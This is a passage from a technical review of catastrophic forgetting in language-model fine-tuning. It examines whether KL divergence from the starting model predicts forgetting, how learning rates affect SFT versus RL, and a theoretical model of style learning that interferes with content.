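The two arbitrary label sets gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL, the results for both sets and for RL fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). For their language models, the figure was 71%.

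They attribute the weaker fit in language models to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, noting that the errors of the fit average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so the average doesn't show whether they come from noise or from a cause the fit leaves out.

KL and forgetting would be somewhat correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated, because a higher learning rate or a longer run tends to increase both. But this can't fully explain the correlation, because the same changes also tend to move the weights further, and the distance the weights moved predicted forgetting poorly.

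### Rival predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to other measures of change in the ParityMNIST networks:

| Measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ on new-task inputs | 0.96 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$ on new-task inputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on new-task inputs | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
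| Change in hidden activations (L1, L2) | 0.52, 0.55 |
| Change in weights, L1 | 0.34 |
| Change in weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |

Measures of how the outputs changed mostly predicted forgetting better than measures of how the weights changed. Even the last measure in the table, which used old-task data to estimate how much each weight mattered, reached only 0.58. Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. Joshi and colleagues found something similar in language models, where neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished SFT runs with catastrophic forgetting from runs without it. They say that how to find a warning sign without using old tasks is an open question, but the signals they list don't include KL.

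Shenfeld and colleagues also ruled out an explanation based on sparsity. Other researchers had found that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights. In Shenfeld and colleagues' setting, this came from training in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away very small updates. When they trained in 32-bit precision, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same.

They conclude that no other measure predicts forgetting nearly as well as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. That overstates the difference between the two directions of the KL divergence, since 0.93 is close to 0.96.

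### Labels chosen to stay close

If KL divergence from the starting model determines forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels keep the network close to that model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with oracle labels. For each image, they considered the distributions that give probability only to correct labels, and calculated the one closest to the pretrained network's output.

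This keeps the network's own proportions among the correct labels. Suppose that for an image of a 4 the network gives the label 4 a probability of 0.30, each other even label 0.15, and the odd labels 0.10 in total. The oracle then uses the label 4 a third of the time and each other even label a sixth of the time.

SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL and had the best trade-off of all the methods. This is stronger evidence than the fitted curves, because the researchers changed the distance deliberately and forgetting changed with it. It also shows that SFT can cause little forgetting without on-policy data. But the oracle labels reduce total variation distance and gradient size as well as KL, so the experiment supports staying close to the starting model in general more than any particular measure of closeness.

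### Why on-policy training might stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL stays close because a reward of 1 or 0 acts as a filter on the model's own responses. If $S$ is the set of correct responses, discarding the wrong ones turns a distribution $p$ into

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \;\text{ for } y \text{ in } S, \qquad q(y) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

Their Lemma 5.1 shows that, of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The proof is short. For any distribution $q$ that is always correct,

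$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$. The other term is zero only when $q$ keeps the proportions that $p$ had among correct responses.

Take again the starting model that gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, where only the third is wrong. The distance to each of several perfect policies, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), is:

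| Policy | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ |
|---|---|
| Keeps the starting proportions (0.83, 0.17, 0) | 0.51 |
| Always gives the first answer | 0.69 |
| Gives each correct answer half the time | 0.80 |
| Always gives the second answer | 2.30 |

SFT on a dataset that contains only the second answer pushes the model toward the policy in the last row. All four policies have perfect accuracy on the new task, so accuracy can't show which one training has reached.

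Theorem 5.2 extends the lemma from one round of filtering to a whole training run. It states that policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO and REINFORCE, converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $P^*$ is the set of policies that are always correct and $\Pi$ is the set that the model can represent. The proof treats each update as a pair of operations. It filters the current policy's responses, then finds the policy in $\Pi$ that best fits the filtered distribution.

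### Where the theorem falls short

The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, a reward of 1 or 0, and an exponential family of policies, such as a model with one adjustable logit per response. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family, so real training may not reach the closest policy.

Two of the theorem's other conditions conflict unless every response is correct. Every policy in $\Pi$ must give every response nonzero probability, but at least one policy must never produce an incorrect response. So at best the theorem describes a limit that training approaches.

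The proof also requires each update to fit the filtered distribution exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total. In the three-answer example, one exact fit would take the model to (0.83, 0.17, 0). In practice, policy gradient takes a small step in that direction and then samples again. In the earlier calculation, small steps along the gradient of expected reward led to about (0.96, 0.03, 0.01). By the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 0.0001, the first answer is more than 300 times as likely as the second, compared with five times at the start. In the limit, the model always gives the first answer, and its KL is 0.69 instead of the exact fit's 0.51.

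So policy gradient can fail to reach the closest correct policy even in a model with one logit per answer, where the theorem should apply most directly. It still ends up much closer to the starting model than SFT on the second answer would, because it favours answers that were already likely. That weaker claim is enough to explain why RL usually moves the model less than SFT on another model's responses does.

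### The direction of KL in the theorem and in the law

The theorem minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, but the best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. The two differ greatly when the trained model stops giving a wrong answer altogether. In the example, the starting model gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. If the trained model never gives it, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ includes the term $0.4\log(0.4/0)$, which is infinite. Every policy in the table above is therefore infinitely far from the starting model by this measure.

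The appendix of *RL's Razor* has the same problem, because it defines the oracle labels as those that minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,q)$ among labels with perfect accuracy. If the pretrained network gives wrong labels any probability, this divergence is infinite for every such $q$. The mistake is probably harmless, because both directions of the KL lead to the same labels if the infinite part is left out.

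Real models keep some probability on wrong answers, so the KL is finite but depends heavily on how much they keep. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which studies self-distillation, separates this effect from the rest. If $s_0$ and $s$ are the success rates before and after training, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = s_0\log\frac{s_0}{s} + (1-s_0)\log\frac{1-s_0}{1-s} + s_0 K_{\text{right}} + (1-s_0) K_{\text{wrong}}.$$

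$K_{\text{right}}$ is the KL between the two models' distributions over correct answers alone, and $K_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for wrong answers. Both are zero for a model that keeps its proportions within each group. In the example, such a model is at a distance of 1.18 with a 99% success rate and 2.09 with a 99.9% success rate. The only difference is that the second model makes fewer mistakes, and it's hard to see why that should nearly double the damage to an unrelated skill. *Denser ≠ Better* therefore assumes the law only for models with the same success rate on the new task.

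At equal success rates, the measure is more informative. These three models are all correct 99% of the time:

| Model | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the starting proportions (0.825, 0.165, 0.01) | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Policy gradient (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) | 0.55 | 1.27 |
| Mostly the second answer (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 2.16 | 3.20 |

Both directions rank the models in the same order here, which may be why they predicted forgetting almost equally well in ParityMNIST.

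### Language models that don't follow the curve

Chen and colleagues tested the law on their two smaller models, estimating $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ from 100 examples of each new task. The table puts each KL next to the drop reported earlier, in percentage points:

| Model and new task | Self-SFT KL | Self-SFT drop | SFT KL | SFT drop | GRPO KL | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
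| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

In every row, GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop, as the law predicts. The correlation was 0.52 over all 18 results and 0.37 without GRPO. Between Self-SFT and SFT, the method with the larger KL had the smaller drop in four of the six rows, though the two drops were almost equal in one of those four.

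KL values also can't be compared across tasks. Qwen moved 34.9 nats when trained with GRPO on Countdown and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. It moved only 3.0 nats when trained with Self-SFT on MMLU but lost 14.0 points. Judging by KL alone, a developer would have wrongly expected the Countdown model to forget more.

These results rule out a single curve for all tasks, but they don't refute the law in the form that Shenfeld and colleagues tested, with many runs on one task. Chen and colleagues had few runs per task and noisy estimates, and a correlation measures how well a straight line fits, not a curve.

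Self-SFT also shows a gap between theory and practice. Its ideal target is the closest correct policy in Lemma 5.1, the equivalent of the oracle labels, yet it moved Llama 39.3 nats on MMLU, almost ten times as far as GRPO did. Training toward a nearby target evidently doesn't keep the model close to where it started. One likely reason is that the dataset contains at most five responses per prompt, so SFT can make those responses much more likely instead of preserving the distribution they came from.

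Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law on models that learn new facts from documents. They used KUP, a set of 5,000 invented news articles, and BioASQ, a set of biomedical texts. For each condition, they correlated the KL per token on the training documents with forgetting in instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics (MATH):

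| Model and documents | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen 7B, KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama 8B, BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 7B, BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four correlations on BioASQ are negative, meaning that models that moved further forgot less. But each correlation rests on only six points, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. There was also less forgetting to predict on BioASQ. Ordinary fine-tuning on it left Llama's IFEval score unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on KUP lowered the score by 17 points. The study doesn't clearly support the law, but it is only weak evidence against the law.

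*CRAFT* (2026) also reports a negative correlation, −0.65 over 11 tasks, but its merging step explains this one. The method trains on a task, then merges only part of the result into an adjustment shared with earlier tasks. The further the task has drifted, the smaller the part it merges. The researchers measured KL before merging, so a large KL led to a small final change.

### From new prompts to old ones

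Most mathematical results connecting KL to forgetting use KL measured on the old prompts. *TMS* (2026) proves that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score on an old task can change by at most the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)}$ over that task's prompts. A KL of 0.02 on every prompt limits the change to 20 percentage points, but at a KL of 0.5 the bound no longer restricts the change. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar bound, also using the old task's data, and warns that a KL penalty on new prompts can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. Marek and colleagues likewise attribute forgetting to drift on the pretraining distribution.

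The law therefore also needs a link from movement on new prompts to movement on old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no explanation for this link, but suggest interference between representations or limited capacity as possible causes.

They do have evidence that the two kinds of movement occur together. At each training step on ParityMNIST, they compared the direction of the weight update with the direction that would most increase the loss on clothing. Steps that caused a larger KL change on the digits tended to point more towards that direction. In a separate test, they compared how language models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, which were unrelated to the new task, before and after training. SFT changed these representations more than RL did. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the RL-trained model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar new-task accuracy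 scored 0.56.

Shared weights could produce this pattern. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) uses a kernel that connects old inputs to new ones to predict how training will shift a network's outputs on the old inputs. If training moves the weights in a fixed direction, doubling a small move roughly quadruples the KL on both new and old prompts. Within one set-up, the KL on new prompts could then be a good predictor of the KL on old prompts.

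How much an update changes the output on old prompts, relative to new ones, depends on its direction. Suppose that moving two weights by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ changes the output on new prompts by $\Delta_1 + \Delta_2$ and the output on old prompts by $\Delta_1$ alone. The updates (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) then produce the same KL on new prompts, but only (0.2, 0) changes the output on old prompts.

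All the ParityMNIST runs trained the same small network on the same images, so the ratio may have varied little among them. Different language tasks can move a model in very different directions, and one update can affect old skills unequally. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 7B on KUP, its mathematics score fell by 25 points, but its score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, fell by less than 2. A developer using KL as a warning sign would therefore have to calibrate it for each new task by testing at least a few old behaviours directly.

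## Whether the learning rate explains the difference

Taking smaller steps is the simplest way to keep a model close to its starting point. In several of the comparisons above, RL's learning rate was ten to fifty times lower than SFT's. Two papers from autumn 2026 test whether these smaller steps, rather than the on-policy data, protected old behaviour.

### Changing one setting at a time in distillation

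For their distillation experiments, Piskorz and colleagues trained a separate Llama-3.1-8B teacher for each of three tasks: medical questions, science questions and Countdown with three numbers. They then distilled each teacher into a Llama-3.2-1B student for 150 steps. The training text came from either the teacher or the student, the loss was forward or reverse KL, and the learning rate was $10^{-5}$ or $5\times10^{-5}$. They ran every combination with three random seeds and measured forgetting on seven unrelated benchmarks.

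At the low learning rate, the average score on old tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the high rate it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. The students didn't need the high rate to learn, since those trained with forward KL reached 71–73% on the new tasks at both rates. In a finer sweep on Countdown, forgetting rose steadily with the learning rate. At equal rates, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than the student's own in nearly every comparison.

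The pattern held for Qwen 2.5 models, for training without gradient clipping (a cap on the length of the gradient), and when KL was estimated from sampled tokens. It also held on mathematics problems with responses of about 600 tokens instead of about 100, though with only one run per condition. In one Qwen experiment at the high learning rate, also with a single seed, forgetting got worse as the text became more typical of the student.

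On-policy text did have some benefits. Students trained on their own text did better on a harder version of Countdown with four numbers, although this lead didn't reliably survive a later round of RL. In another test, the teacher had instructions to reason only in Spanish. Nearly every student learned to reason in Spanish, but those trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English. On-policy training therefore preserved an old behaviour that a benchmark average could miss. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the teacher still assigned high probability to English continuations when it was given English text to continue, which in the two-mode model means that the target still contained the old mode.

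In the distillation experiment, both kinds of student are trained to match the same teacher, whereas RL with a reward builds its target from the model's own responses. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of who writes the text, but it can't test whether RL forgets less because its target is closer to the model. The students were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### Rerunning the earlier comparisons

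Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, had already reported that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the damage from SFT at comparable performance on the new task. Joshi and colleagues checked whether this applied to the experiments behind the on-policy explanation. After their reruns of Chen and colleagues' SFT on two Llama models, they changed only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step). The gains and drops, in percentage points, were:

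| Model and new task | Original SFT gain | Original SFT drop | Gentler SFT gain | Gentler SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 | 33.0 | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

The gentler settings removed at least four fifths of the drop in every row. On MMLU they also increased the gain, so the original settings were poor even for learning the new task. GRPO still has an advantage in three of the four rows. It ran at only one setting per row, so tuning might improve it too.

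The same thing happened with the tool-use task from the work on self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which a model learns from a copy of itself that sees an example answer. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a gentler SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than a more aggressive one, a difference of one question out of 97, and kept 9.27 points more on old tasks. Instruction following fell from 73% to 40% in the aggressive run, but only to 70% in the gentler one.

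The SDFT work also reported that SFT on tool use destroys what a model has just learned about science. Joshi and colleagues reproduced this with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ in both rounds. When they lowered the rate to $10^{-5}$ and halved the batch size in the second round, the model learned tool use and retained its science knowledge.

### Choosing settings for both gain and retention

Developers usually pick the settings that give the best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues instead pick the run with the highest

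$$\text{gain} - \text{drop},$$

where the drop is an average over nine kinds of old ability. They measure both on validation questions and report results on separate test questions, except for tool use, which has too few questions to split. An alternative rule sets a forgetting budget, such as two points, and picks the largest gain within it.

They trained SFT and SDFT at up to seven learning rates and three batch sizes, and gave SDFT twice as many runs because it has an extra setting. The third task was legal questions from the US bar exam. The first rule selected these runs:

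| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 7B, tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B, bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 14B, science | 26.5 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 14B, tool use | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 14B, bar exam | 19.9 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |

SFT did about as well as SDFT on science and tool use at both model sizes, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. When at most three points of forgetting were allowed, SFT could raise the 7B model's bar exam score by only 7.3 points, while SDFT could raise it by 18.5.

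SDFT also tolerates a wider range of learning rates before forgetting becomes severe, and it usually forgets less once that happens. But it can still forget at some settings. Choosing the 7B SDFT run on the bar exam by new-task score alone would have increased the gain by 0.1 points and the drop by 3.1. Choosing the SFT run on science the same way would have increased the gain by 2.2 points and the drop by 7.1. SDFT also takes about 1.9 times as much computation to train.

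The selection rule gives one point on the new task the same weight as one point on the average of nine old abilities, so one extra point of gain offsets a nine-point loss on a single old ability. The SFT science run's average fell by only 1.4 points, but its instruction following fell by 9 points while its coding improved by 6. Its score on resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) fell from 21.5% to 18.0%, and the SDFT run's fell to 13.4%. A developer who cares about refusals would need to set a separate limit on how far that score can fall.

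Testing nine abilities for every setting takes a lot of compute. Most of the abilities rose and fell together, and Joshi and colleagues found that three (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts) were enough to select the same 7B runs. One search started at the smallest batch size, then lowered the learning rate whenever the drop exceeded two points and raised it otherwise. It needed four runs per task instead of 21 and found the best SFT run for science and tool use, but its run for the bar exam was 2.7 points worse than the best.

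### Why smaller steps could do less damage

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters on dialogue data at a range of learning rates. When two runs had reached the same training loss, the one with the higher rate had usually lost more of its general ability, so lower rates do not reduce forgetting simply by teaching the model less. The internal activations of the higher-rate model had also rotated further from those of the starting model.

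To find out why, they measured what happens partway through single training steps. The activations moved roughly in proportion to the size of the step, but the loss fell by less and less as the step got longer. As an illustration, suppose a step of size $a$ moves the activations by $a$ and lowers the loss by $a - a^2/2$:

| Step size | Fall in loss | Movement per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
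| 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 5.0 |

Large steps therefore move the weights further for the same reduction in loss. But this compares single steps from the same point. With a bowl-shaped loss and one weight, two half-size steps to the bottom cover the same distance as one full step. For the extra movement to build up over a whole run, steps would have to overshoot or point in inconsistent directions.

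Suppose each gradient step has one part that always points the same way and another that is random noise. After $N$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the consistent parts have moved the weights a distance proportional to $N\eta$. The random parts partly cancel, so their squared distance grows only as $N\eta^2$. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth and taking five times as many steps therefore gives the same consistent movement but a fifth of the squared random movement. Near an old task's minimum, damage grows in proportion to the squared distance, so the damage from noise falls to a fifth.

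The Llama 8B runs on MMLU fit the idea that forgetting depends more on the size of each step than on the total across steps. The gentler run used a fifth of the original run's learning rate, but its smaller batches gave it eight times as many steps. Its learning rate summed over all steps was therefore 60% higher than the original run's, yet it forgot nothing on average.

Step size can also determine which solution training finds. Rofin and colleagues built a small network with 100 features, in which the old task used features 23 to 66 and the new task used features 0 to 45. There were too few training examples to fix all the weights, so many solutions fitted the data. Training with small steps kept most of the features that only the old task needed, while training with large steps fitted the data equally well but erased much of them.

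How small a step has to be depends on the starting model. Rofin and colleagues found that models become sharper late in pretraining, meaning their outputs change more when the weights move. When fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate, later checkpoints forgot more. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting jumped at the checkpoints where its developers began lowering the pretraining learning rate. The link between sharpness and forgetting is a correlation, and the main comparisons use training loss, so they don't show how well each model did on unseen examples of the new task.

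### A rate that depends on the loss

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, start from the inner product of old and new gradients. It can never exceed the product of their lengths. For the cross-entropy loss used in SFT, the length of the new gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the loss on the batch. If the network's weights and derivatives stay within fixed limits, the rise in old loss from one step satisfies

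$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\,\sqrt{L_{\text{batch}}} + C_2\,\eta^2 L_{\text{batch}}.$$

A batch with a loss of 4 can do about twice as much damage as one with a loss of 1. FINCH compensates by setting the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L_{\text{batch}}}$, using a running average of the loss and an upper limit on the rate. It takes small steps at the start, when the new material is unfamiliar, and larger ones later.

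The bound covers the worst case, in which the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Doubling every gradient therefore hardly changes the step. This probably explains why clipping was a poor substitute for a lower rate. When Prashant and colleagues lowered the cap on gradient length from 1 to 0.01 for Qwen3-4B, forgetting fell only from 9.6 points to 8.3.

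It also means that a high loss doesn't automatically produce a large step in practice, so FINCH may work simply because it starts slowly. In Piskorz and colleagues' main runs, most of the forgetting happened in the first 50 of 150 steps, and Rofin and colleagues found that most of the learning rate's effect on activations also arose early. A slow start would help even if the square root in the bound were irrelevant.

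### When a low rate is not enough

Prashant and colleagues also compared FINCH with ordinary SFT at a low rate. For each task they took the highest rate that kept average forgetting below two points on validation data. The new tasks were facts about invented authors, chemistry questions and writing in Galician. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for Galician, where they are rates of winning or tying against the starting model:

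| Model and new task | SFT score | SFT drop | Low-rate score | Low-rate drop | FINCH score | FINCH drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, new facts | 83.5 | 9.6 | 65.8 | 1.5 | 83.3 | −0.1 |
| Llama 8B, new facts | 83.3 | 9.0 | 69.5 | 1.4 | 84.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 4B, chemistry | 62.5 | 10.9 | 56.7 | −0.6 | 65.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 55.8 | 9.6 | 51.7 | 0.1 | 56.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 4B, Galician | 89.0 | 14.3 | 77.5 | 0.7 | 90.0 | 2.4 |
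| Llama 8B, Galician | 97.0 | 8.5 | 94.0 | 1.8 | 98.5 | 0.5 |

Scores on the new task were between 3 and 18 points lower with the low learning rate, and the drop was largest for new facts. FINCH avoided this drop while training on the same off-policy data with the same loss. These results support the learning rate as a cause of forgetting, but they contradict the idea that developers can simply lower it.

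For cases that need a better balance than a low learning rate gives, Lin and colleagues recommend TALR, which gives less weight to tokens that have a low probability under the model. This is a disadvantage when the training is meant to teach those tokens. In Prashant and colleagues' test on new facts, Qwen reached only 62.5% with TALR.

When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for Self-SFT from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$, accuracy on the new task fell, and even ten passes through the data instead of two didn't recover it. They concluded that SFT typically needs a high rate to learn well. Joshi and colleagues' reruns contradict this for ordinary SFT, since Llama 1B did well on MMLU at an intermediate rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ with small batches. They didn't rerun Self-SFT, so its heavy forgetting on MMLU still lacks a tested explanation.

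The results in *RL's Razor* are harder to explain by poor tuning, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried several SFT learning rates. Joshi and colleagues found SFT runs with little forgetting on the same chemistry task, but they used a model with 7 billion parameters, while Shenfeld and colleagues used one with 3 billion. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in the SDFT work, even when they chose settings for new-task performance alone, and they don't know why.

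Large drops still appear in new work, such as *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reports that SFT lowered general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. Given Joshi and colleagues' results, a drop like this is evidence against SFT itself only if gentler training settings don't remove most of it.

### Which claims conflict

On-policy data is neither necessary nor sufficient to limit forgetting, although Chen and colleagues call it the core factor behind RL's resistance to forgetting. In the case where their SFT runs forgot most, off-policy SFT at a lower learning rate learned as much as GRPO and forgot no more. Piskorz and colleagues' student models lost more than 11 points at the high learning rate even when they trained on their own text.

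Even if the learning rate explains the difference, SFT at commonly used settings still forgets much more than RL at commonly used settings, and a developer who can't test old abilities has good reason to prefer a method that is less sensitive to a poor choice of rate. The learning rate could also affect forgetting by changing how far the model moves from its starting point, as Shenfeld and colleagues' account would predict. Testing this would require comparing KL divergence from the starting model between low-rate and high-rate SFT runs that learned the new task equally well.

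Reward-based RL has not yet been tested across a range of learning rates, as SFT has. Joshi and colleagues ask whether any algorithm avoids severe forgetting at every setting that learns the new task well, and they list RL with verifiers among the methods to examine. To answer this for GRPO, someone would have to run that test and compare GRPO with SFT at equal gains on the new task. If GRPO kept old behaviour even at learning rates where SFT destroys it, the learning rate couldn't explain the whole difference.

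## Interference through shared weights

In the two-mode model, each behaviour has its own mean and width, so training on one affects the other only through the mixture weight or where the two overlap. A neural network, however, computes every behaviour with the same weights, so teaching it a new behaviour can damage an old one even when the two share no responses and every training example is correct.

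### How learning a style can cause wrong answers

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that fitting a teacher's preference for one form of a correct answer over another can be enough to make a model forget. For example, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all answer 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one of them.

The model is a single layer on top of frozen features. It turns a prompt into a feature vector $x$ and answers with one word $a$, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{w_a\cdot x}$. Each word has one of two meanings, and each meaning comes in $n$ styles. The correct meaning depends on the sign of $u\cdot x$, where $u$ is a fixed direction. Every task uses this rule, but each has its own kind of prompt and its own teacher.

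After one prompt, SFT and RL change the weights of each word by

$$\Delta w_a^{\text{SFT}} = \eta\,\big(\mathbf 1[a=a^*]-\pi(a\mid x)\big)\,x, \qquad \Delta w_a^{\text{RL}} = \eta\,\pi(a\mid x)\,\big(r(a)-P\big)\,x.$$

Here $a^*$ is the teacher's word, $r(a)$ is 1 if the word $a$ has the right meaning and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the total probability of words with the right meaning, which is also the average reward. The RL update is exact because it sums over every possible word instead of sampling a few.

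Now split each word's weights into two parts, $w_a = c + s_a$. The content part $c$ is the average over all words with the same meaning, and the style part $s_a$ is what remains. If the model starts with no preference between styles, the updates become:

| | Content, right meaning | Content, wrong meaning | Style, teacher's word | Style, other right words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | $\eta(1-P)x/n$ | $-\eta(1-P)x/n$ | $\eta(1-1/n)x$ | $-\eta x/n$ |
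| RL | $\eta P(1-P)x/n$ | $-\eta P(1-P)x/n$ | 0 | 0 |

SFT and RL move the content parts in the same direction, but RL takes a smaller step. Only SFT changes the style parts. RL gives every correct word the same reward and, at this starting point, the same update, so it doesn't favour one style over another.

SFT's style updates don't cancel over many prompts. Suppose the new task's prompts have an average feature vector $\mu$ at right angles to $u$, and the teacher uses style $a$ for a fraction $\rho_a$ of the answers with that meaning. Apart from a component along $u$, the average style update is

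$$\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\rho_a-\frac1n\Big)\,\mu.$$

The word the teacher uses most often therefore becomes more likely on every prompt that resembles the new task's average prompt, including prompts where that word has the wrong meaning.

### A worked example

Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that takes two features as input and answers "yes", "yep", "no" or "nope". Either "yes" or "yep" is correct when the first feature is positive, and either "no" or "nope" is correct when it is negative. The second feature does not affect the correct answer, but it averages 2 on the old task and 3 on the new one. The model starts with weights (0.5, 0) for "yes" and "yep" and (−0.5, 0) for "no" and "nope", so it makes no mistakes on either task. On the new task, the teacher uses "yes" 99 times as often as "yep", but uses "no" and "nope" equally often.

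To make the effect visible, take one large step of $\eta = 0.1$, averaged over all new prompts. The old prompt (−0.1, 2) calls for a no, and the words' logits on it change as follows:

| Word | Before training | After SFT | After exact RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| yep | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| no | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| nope | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The average logit of "yes" and "yep" is still −0.05, so the content part still favours the right answer. But the model answers with its highest-scoring word, which is now "yes".

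With a small step size, SFT's error on the old task rose to 13.4% and then fell to 1.25% after a million steps, while RL's error stayed at zero. SFT provably recovers if the step size is small enough, because both tasks follow the same rule and SFT's content parts keep growing until they outweigh the style parts. In the two-mode model, however, longer training on new data makes forgetting worse.

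The error on the new task was even higher, peaking at 19.4%. This example captures only part of what happens in the language-model experiments, where SFT usually improved performance on the new task but reduced it on old ones.

### What the style model assumes

The main theorem, which proves that SFT forgets and RL does not, relies on these assumptions:

- The features are frozen, and every answer is a single word.
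- There are two meanings, with equally many styles, and every task uses the same rule to choose between them.
- The prompts follow a bell curve whose mean is at right angles to the direction $u$.
- The starting model is always right on the old task and has no preference between styles.
- The new teacher has a stronger preference for one style in one meaning than in the other.
- Both methods take average steps over all possible prompts, and RL also sums over all possible answers.

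The proof that SFT forgets covers only a short training time, about the first three steps of the small-step run above.

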